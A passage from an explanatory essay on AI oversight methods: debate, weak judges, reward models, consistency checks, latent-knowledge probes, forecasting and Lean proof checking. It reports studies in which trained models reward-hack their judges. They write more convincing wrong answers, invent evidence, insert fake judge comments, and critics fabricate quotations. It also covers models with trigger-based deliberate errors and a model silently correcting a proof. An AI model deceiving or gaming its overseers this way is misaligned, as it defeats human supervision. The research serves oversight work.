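Debate ranks first when the AI is right less than 70% of the time. Above 70%, accepting every verdict ranks first and debate ranks last. The table is based on the assumption that people would treat a better AI the same way. In practice they would probably trust it more, and a more capable AI might argue better for the truth, for falsehood or for both.

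The debates about unfamiliar science support the same conclusion. Carro and colleagues did not measure how often the debaters' own answers were right, but five of the six AI judges in the table above were right about 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything. A participant who copied the answers of any of those five would have done far better than the people who read a debate, who were right 58.6% of the time.

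Recchia and colleagues directly compared GPT-3.5 alone with people assisted by it in a preliminary trial with 192 people. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could chat with it and 73% for those who also saw one round of arguments for each answer. The researchers knew of no experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than by consulting a leading model that chose which answer to defend.

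A person who outscores an AI with its help may still not be good at spotting its mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gets 70% of four-option questions right, and a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 and guesses the rest. Alone, she scores about 55. If she answers the 40 herself and copies the chatbot on the other 60, she scores about 82. That is more than either would score alone, and she hasn't examined any of the chatbot's arguments.

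Recchia and colleagues think this partly explains why people with a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and unaided people in the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues. On that trial's general knowledge questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the chatbot, and worse the longer they talked. This isn't proof, because harder questions probably also led to longer conversations. But the strategy can't help when people know none of the answers, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

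The case for debate is stronger when nobody has measured the AI's accuracy, or when the AI may be choosing its answers to mislead. A good record on earlier questions is then weak evidence that the next answer is right, and a person who accepts every verdict has no protection against wrong ones. In a debate, the other side still has a reason to object.

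## Weaker models as judges, and training on a judge's verdicts

Human judges are slow and expensive. Experiments with them usually collect hundreds or a few thousand verdicts, and training a model on a judge's verdicts takes far more. Researchers therefore often use a language model as the judge and a more capable model for the debaters. The gap between the two models represents the gap between a person and an AI system that knows more than the person does. Researchers can widen or narrow the gap between the models by replacing either one.

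A weak model may not judge as a person would. In the debates about unfamiliar science, people's verdicts improved, but the accuracy of Gemma, a small model, fell to chance. Models can also be too agreeable. Arnesen, Rein and Michael report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that GPT-4 Turbo sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. They retrained the model on human judges' verdicts before using it. A judge from the same developer as the debaters may also share their blind spots. A model also has no stake in the outcome, unlike the raters on X who could not agree about Spencer Pratt's votes.

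### Debates that the judge only reads

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest early test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They turned nine benchmarks, from reading comprehension to mathematics and college-level science, into two-option questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and four models served as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task.

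The researchers also let each judge answer without any help, which is a harder baseline to beat. When the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When everyone had the same information, it helped much less:

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | lower |
| GPT-3.5 | higher (p = 0.037) |
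| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | lower |

In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend. On the text questions without a hidden article, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges believed it about as readily when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. Adding an opponent made them much better at noticing wrong choices, but they also rejected more right ones. Overall accuracy stayed about the same for the best judge and fell for the weaker ones. This would be expected with an AI that is usually right, because rejecting even a small share of its right choices can cancel the gain from catching wrong ones.

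### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate is useful if nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model then acts as a critic and agrees or disagrees with the solution. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model labels the solution right or wrong.

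The researchers scored the labels with macro F1, which here gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions. If 60.8% of the solutions were right, a judge that approved everything would be 60.8% accurate, but its macro F1 would be only 0.38.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems. The table shows the judge's macro F1 when it saw the solution alone, the solution with further arguments from its author, and the full debate.

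| Debaters and judge | Task | Solution alone | With its author's defence | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
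| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues compare the last two columns and count five successes out of eight. The results look less favourable when compared with the column for the solution alone. On mathematics, the author's defence made all three judges worse, so part of the critic's apparent benefit came from undoing that harm. With the gpt-oss models, the judge did as well on mathematics when it saw only the solution as it did with the critic.

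The gains in the first three rows are large by either comparison. In plain accuracy, debate beat the author's defence by 7.6 to 10.9 points. Most of the improvement came from judges catching wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. Rebuttals made almost no difference, so a single critique would have done nearly as well.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's points instead of just summarising them. They examined samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. For the three successful pairs in the original paper, the judge did so in at least 91% of the reviewed cases from full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after reading the author's defence, but in only 31% after a debate.

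Their later figures cast doubt on how much even the better judges check. The judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Recall here is roughly the share of solutions the judge labelled correctly. The problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. But the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. If so, much of the gain came from deferring to a stronger model.

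The two conditions fit most of the 2024 results. Debaters who can quote a hidden article have an advantage over the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn from copies of itself, and Gemma was probably too weak to use the arguments. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro may have gained little because half of what they read supported an assigned wrong answer, whereas the critics in 2026 were not assigned an answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues do not claim to have fully reconciled the two sets of results, and they note that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

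One commenter called the method "a scaffolded grader" because its critic was free to agree, and said that research on oversight needs to test debaters who are trying to win. The researchers accepted that their version wasn't adversarial. A critic with no reason to mislead could behave very differently once training rewards it for winning.

### How rewarding approval can go wrong

When developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards, they are training the model to win approval. Let *a* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *p* the share of right answers that the judge approves, and *q* the share of wrong answers that it approves. The average reward is then

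*A* = *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and the judge approves 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If the model is rewarded for each approval, its average reward is 75%. If it learns to get 75% of its answers right, the reward rises to 77.5%. If it instead learns to write more convincing wrong answers, so that the judge approves 60% of them, the reward rises to 81%, although no more of its answers are right.

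Researchers who know the true answers can detect this by measuring the correlation between an answer being right and the judge approving it. This measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In terms of the shares above, it equals

(*p* − *q*) × √[*a*(1 − *a*) / (*A*(1 − *A*))]

In the example, it falls from 0.53 to 0.35 as the reward rises from 75% to 81%. A developer without the true answers would see only the rising reward.

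### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that ordinary training can have this effect on people. They trained one small model to answer two-option questions about long passages and another to write programs. Training directly on human ratings would have cost too much, so they used substitutes for the rewards. For the reading questions, they used two models of human ratings, one based on verdicts about similar answers and the other on the preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because people who checked programs tended to write a few simple tests.

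The researchers then asked people to judge the model's answers from before and after training. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. They also hired ten students who knew Python, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
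|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

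Before training, the model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more plausible evidence or picked misleading quotations from the passage. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but often failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

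A comparison experiment suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people much less often. They also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did hardly better than guessing on the model in this study.

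These were small models by today's standards, and the readers didn't have time to study a passage of several thousand words. With more time, they might have caught more errors. But the time limits are realistic, because companies collect many of their ratings from people who spend only a minute or so on each answer.

### Adding a critic to the training

A critic could make such training safer by pointing out wrong answers that the judge would otherwise approve. In the earlier example, an extra percentage point of accuracy raises the reward by *p* − *q*, or 0.5 points. If the critic's help meant that the judge approved only 10% of wrong answers, the same improvement would raise the reward by 0.8 points, and the model would gain less from merely sounding right.

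Developers need to know whether training a model to debate makes its own answers more accurate, but early attempts to train debaters couldn't test this directly. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates about stories and assigned each side an answer, so half of the training consisted of defending wrong answers. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this did not happen with consultancy.

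Google DeepMind tested that in August 2026, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues). One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, called Alice, solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and another, called Bob, criticises her solution. Both are trained throughout. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not trained and solves about 67% of the problems by itself. Alice starts slightly below that level and soon passes it.

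The judge reads each exchange and gives eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six are in her favour, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice for matching them.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
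|---|---|
| Judge reads her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the true answer | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers shows roughly how much better Alice could have become. Using the unrounded figures, the critic recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between the judge's rewards and perfect ones. The gain itself is only about two percentage points, and the upper figure comes from a single training run. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that the critic improved peak accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

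They give more weight to what happened after the peak. Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell, and the correlation between the two weakened. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. The method is meant for tasks where nobody has the true answers, so a developer could not tell when accuracy was highest and stop training then. For such tasks, a method that holds its accuracy is safer than one that briefly reaches a similar level and then declines.

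Without Bob, Alice learned to mislead the judge by inserting comments in her solutions that were written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice did not develop these tricks when Bob was there, though she still took unjustified shortcuts.

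Some of the difference may come from slower training, which could have delayed Alice's discovery of tricks. The team cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player version stable. Also, only about half of each batch trained Alice.

In other experiments in the paper, the team weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge stayed reliable longest when Alice could answer Bob's critique, less long when Bob had the last word, and for the shortest time when there was no critic. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not train their debaters.

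Asking the judge to choose between two solutions didn't prevent reward hacking. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to whether it was correct.

### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob can win by finding real errors or by convincing the judge that a correct solution is wrong. In early trials, his critiques became so long and persuasive that he won almost every time. According to the team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The main results come from versions in which Bob lost reward if he exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

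Even with a limit, Bob learned some bad habits. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of the problem and used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict in his favour. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. One version of his instructions told him to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. He often confirmed them at first, but the rewards overrode the instructions, and by late in training he rarely conceded anything.

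*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes another 2026 experiment, in which Wells and colleagues found a similar problem. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse.

The DeepMind team points to differences between the two experiments. Wells and colleagues used easier problems that their starting model had already largely mastered. The DeepMind team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's hidden reasoning, which made it weaker and left it something to learn. The DeepMind experiment used more capable models and harder problems, and both solver and critic had more room to improve. The limits on Bob's critiques also matter, since DeepMind's own critic overwhelmed the judge without such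 limits. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

The formula for the reward suggests how a solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge approves only 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. An extra percentage point of accuracy then raises the reward by 0.25 points, compared with 0.5 in the original example, so the solver still gains by being right, but by less. If the critic gets the judge to reject right and wrong answers equally often, the reward no longer favours right ones.

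The DeepMind team cares little about Bob's honesty, because it would discard him after training and use only Alice's first answer. The blog post compares him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as he can whatever the facts. That may be good enough for training, but a critic trained this way could be a poor guide for someone who reads a debate to decide for herself whether a claim is true, because she would have to deal with Bob's bluffs.

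It is also uncertain whether the critic needs to learn. In the DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, a critic that was kept fixed during training was no better than no critic. Gould and colleagues (2026) found that a critic improved the solver's answers, but that making the critic more effective added little. They selected the best of many attempts instead of training the models, so their results may not apply to longer training.

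### From mathematics to disputed claims

Mathematics is a good place to look for reward hacking, because researchers can compare every verdict with the truth. The DeepMind experiment shows that training on a weaker judge's verdicts can take a model beyond the judge's ability. Even without Bob, Alice reached 72.6%, compared with the judge's 67%. The experiment also shows how easily such training goes wrong when a fixed judge is the only source of reward. There is little reason to expect a judge to be harder to fool about the effects of mask mandates than about a mathematics problem.

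The benefits of a critic may not carry over as easily to contested claims. When Bob says that Alice skipped a step, the judge can try to fill it in. But a judge can understand an objection to a study of mask mandates without knowing how much weight to give it. The DeepMind team warns that a persuasive but mistaken argument may be much harder to recognise when there is no exact answer to check it against.

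Word limits could also do more harm on such questions. A critic can identify a wrong calculation in 150 words, but it may need more to explain why one flawed trial still deserves more weight than five observational studies. A higher limit would give it more room to explain, but also more room for rhetoric.

The conditions that predict success are hard to check. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to find out in advance whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does. That requires similar questions with known answers, so it has the same problem as sandwiching when specialists disagree. Measuring whether the judge is becoming less reliable during training also requires such answers.

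The DeepMind team suggests using a stronger model's verdicts in place of the missing answers while smaller models do the training. This could reveal tricks that fool the small judge but not the large one, though it would miss any error that both accept.

A closer test would use empirical claims that specialists have settled but that the judge cannot easily look up, and withhold the answers from the judge for use in scoring. The critic would then have to argue about measurements and study design instead of algebra, and researchers could still see whether the judge was being fooled. The test would ideally score the reasoning too, because someone weighing a disputed claim may have only the argument to judge by. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge decided only whether Alice's final answer was correct, so she could earn full reward for a right answer with a faulty argument.

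## Checks that do not depend on a person weighing arguments

Debate, consultancy and critiques all end with a judge deciding how good an argument is. Four kinds of check avoid this step, though none works on every contested claim. Researchers can look for contradictions in a model's answers, read its internal state, score its forecasts once the outcomes are known, or verify its proofs with a program.

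### Contradictions

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that mask mandates reduced infections in some country and, when asked separately, a 45% probability that they did not. The two figures should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, and you can see this without knowing anything about masks.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions, where people often cannot say which answer is right but can still tell when answers are inconsistent. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of two equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better, then worse, then better again, although a record cannot get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record.

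*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method by measuring a contradiction by how much money a bettor could make from it. At the prices above, the model would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the mandates worked, and 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they didn't. Whoever sells it both tickets collects $1.15 and pays out $1 either way. Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to forecast more accurately, so consistency can give a hint of accuracy before the results are known.

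But removing a contradiction does little to make a model more accurate. The obvious fix is to average the 70% with the 55% that the second answer implies, which gives 62.5% for the claim and 37.5% for its negation. The table shows the sum of the two answers' squared errors.

| | Original answers (70% and 45%) | Repaired answers (62.5% and 37.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| If the mandates worked | 0.293 | 0.281 |
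| If they did not | 0.793 | 0.781 |

The repair reduces the error by about 0.011 whatever the truth is, while leaning towards the wrong side adds 0.5. A model that gave 0% and 100% would pass the check perfectly, even if the mandates had worked.

Consistency checks can miss false answers because they only compare a model's answers with each other. A model that had learned from one school of epidemiology could answer hundreds of related questions without contradicting itself and repeat that school's mistakes in all of them. Developers could also train a model to make its probabilities add up without teaching it anything about masks.

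Consistency checks have the advantage of working even on claims that specialists dispute or that no event will settle. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives "mask mandates cut infections by at least 20%" a higher probability than "mask mandates cut infections by at least 10%". The person who writes the check has to make sure that its rule holds. "Masks work" and "masks are useless" could both deserve a low probability if masks help a little, even though the two claims sound like opposites.

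### What a model knows and what it reports

A model could also give consistent answers even though it has, in some sense, the information to reject them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Thieves could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A system good enough to predict the footage might represent the theft internally, while a person watching the screen would see a diamond.

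The owner would like to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" She can only train it on cases where she knows the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- one that translates what the system knows into an answer
- one that works out what a person looking at the footage would believe, and says that

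The two reporters disagree only when the person is wrong, and those cases never appear in the training data with the correct label. The second reporter may even be easier to learn, since the system was trained on a lot of text about what people believe. A chatbot's answer about mask mandates could come from either kind of reporter.

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method looks at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It works like this:

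1. Take a yes-or-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the activations for each version.
3. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the word itself gives nothing away.
4. Train a probe, a very simple classifier, to turn each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true.

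The training uses no correct answers. If the probe gives *p⁺* to the "Yes" version and *p⁻* to the "No" version, it tries to minimise

(*p⁺* − (1 − *p⁻*))² + min(*p⁺*, *p⁻*)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, because otherwise the probe could answer 50% to everything.

| *p⁺* and *p⁻* | First term | Second term | Total |
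|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2025 | 0.225 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It also remained accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to answer wrongly. However, the probe doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one, because swapping them leaves the loss unchanged, so someone has to determine that using other information.

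### Why a probe may find something else

Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, not only whether the answer is true. For example, a probe could track whether a question has an even number of letters. If it gives the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd, its loss is exactly zero.

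They also showed that this happens in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each film review, the probe often learned which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could learn her opinion. This is close to the second reporter in the vault example, whose answers match what somebody believes.

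*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a partial fix, which is to group similar activations and normalise them within each group. This removes many distractions of the first kind, but it does not separate a model's knowledge from its representation of what a person would say.

Probes look better when researchers can give them some correct answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers trained probes on prompts where the model answered truthfully, then tested them on prompts containing "Bob". The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the performance lost to the mistakes, and 75% on questions harder than the ones it was trained on. So the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. But these mistakes were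 artificial and had an obvious trigger. A probe also cannot find the right answer about mask mandates in a model that learned only a wrong one.

### Labels that a model finds for itself

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) had a model label a whole dataset by itself, without a probe. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others and the labels don't contradict each other. For large datasets, the model first labels everything and repairs the contradictions. The method then splits the data into parts, trains the model on all but one, and has it relabel the remaining part. This repeats until the labels are consistent with each other.

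Training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones for checking mathematics solutions, spotting common misconceptions and judging which of two chatbot replies is better. The result on misconceptions is encouraging, because a method that only found popular beliefs should have failed there. But those misconceptions are famous, and the training text contains plenty of corrections.

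A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), explains why this can work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the model gives to all of its answers. The most coherent answers are then the simplest ones by the model's own standards. Choosing them raises accuracy when the model's starting assumptions are already a good approximation of how the real answers arise. The paper puts debate between copies of a model in the same family of methods.

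Disputed questions cause trouble for that condition. Suppose a model labels 500 claims about mask mandates. One coherent set of labels relies on comparisons between regions, and another relies only on randomised trials. In each set, any label is easy to predict from the rest, so the method will settle on whichever set is more natural to the model, which might just be the one it has read more often. Wen and colleagues also found that the method fails if the idea to be elicited isn't already prominent in the model. For instance, it couldn't discover that a user happened to prefer poems about the sun.

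Methods that read or exploit a model's internal knowledge could in principle check any claim for which the model has the answer, including one that no specialist has settled. So far, though, researchers can confirm that such a method has found knowledge rather than a good imitation of it only on questions whose answers they already have.

### Forecasts that events settle

Forecasting avoids that difficulty because the model can't have memorised an answer that doesn't exist yet. Like the eclipse prediction in Goldman's example, a forecast can't be checked when it is made, but anyone can check it later.

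The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, it uses market questions, which come from sites where people bet on or predict events, and dataset questions, which are generated automatically from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. The human comparison group consists of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

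The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model in the test, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap of 0.020 in about 15 months. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the gap had probably closed. The differences between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI and xAI were small enough to be due to chance, though this does not show that they are equally good.

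Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all come from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed, and the institute has to use statistics to compare forecasters who answered different questions. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that AI does best on dataset questions, which have a long history to extrapolate from. On market questions, superforecasters still led by 80.3 to 75.8 in April 2026.

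Even the market questions need a better baseline. Forecasters in the test see the current market price, so they can copy it. In *The Copier Line*, a forum post with published code, Dominus (2026) looked at the 527 forecasters tested by August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. They would have scored higher by copying it, just as the reader discussed earlier would have scored higher by accepting every verdict. None of the forecasters, including the superforecasters, did clearly better than the price once he allowed for the number of comparisons.

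Other claims of parity rest on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on past rounds of ForecastBench. A search engine can leak the outcome in such a test, though the researchers found leaks in only 1.65% of search results. The gap is also tiny. If two forecasters' scores on a single question typically differ by 0.1, it would take about 4,400 questions to establish a difference of 0.003 at two standard errors:

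(2 × 0.1 / 0.003)² ≈ 4,400

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated from another comparison and still put the top professionals slightly ahead in 2026, with parity about six months away. I think the best AI systems are now close to the best people on questions that resolve soon, and I would be only slightly wrong if either side turned out to lead.

### Why a good record may not carry over

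A good record on such questions is better evidence than most of what readers have to go on. But the dispute about mask mandates is about a cause, and forecasts mostly test predictions. Suppose two models both predict that infections will fall after a region introduces a mandate, one because masks reduce transmission and the other because regions introduce mandates when people are already becoming more careful. If infections fall, both models score well, and the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

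Researchers could ask a model to forecast something closer to the dispute, such as what the next large review of mask trials will conclude. The forecast can be scored once the review is published, but this rewards the model for predicting what reviewers will believe, as the second reporter does in the vault example. If the reviewers share a mistake, a model that anticipates it gets the better score.

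Developers can also improve a forecaster with thousands of resolved questions about prices and elections, but they never get such answers to correct a model's judgements about mandates in 2020. A forecasting record is most informative about claims that could have been forecasting questions, such as whether a finding will hold up when another team repeats the study.

### Proofs that a program can check

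Mathematics offers a much stronger check, but only for a narrower set of claims. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write out a proof in full. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written separate kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

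The kernel's verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive a proof is or who wrote it. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem that looks like the one they wanted but means something else. A person has to read the statement, which may be one line long even if the proof has millions.

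In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten research problems, each with a Lean proof, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October the company released 722 less thoroughly checked manuscripts, written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the results.

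Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Within a day of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

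Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this isn't an error rate because, as with Full Fact's 39 errors, we don't know how many manuscripts anyone has checked properly. Independent review has so far been patchy. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, thought seven were notable, and found only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs without Lean verification to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In late November nobody had yet checked the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report. A number theorist who works on related questions said he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

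### A correct proof and a different explanation

A Lean proof can also be correct while the written argument beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a simple example. They wanted to show that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. Asked to turn this argument into Lean, ChatGPT quietly used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that the Lean code had passed might have concluded that the written proof was fine.

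Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the solution OpenAI announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. In one place, the paper states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

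The mismatch matters a lot to someone who wants to learn from the argument, but hardly at all to someone who only wants the verdict. It is also an unusually clear example of a model's explanation differing from the reasoning that supports its answer.

### A proof that nobody understands yet

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared it correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

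They answered four questions that Buzzard had published the week before: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a flaw in Lean. The answer to the first was particularly good because the statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

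For the other three, dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but the result depends on programs that other people can rerun, not on Claude's opinion.

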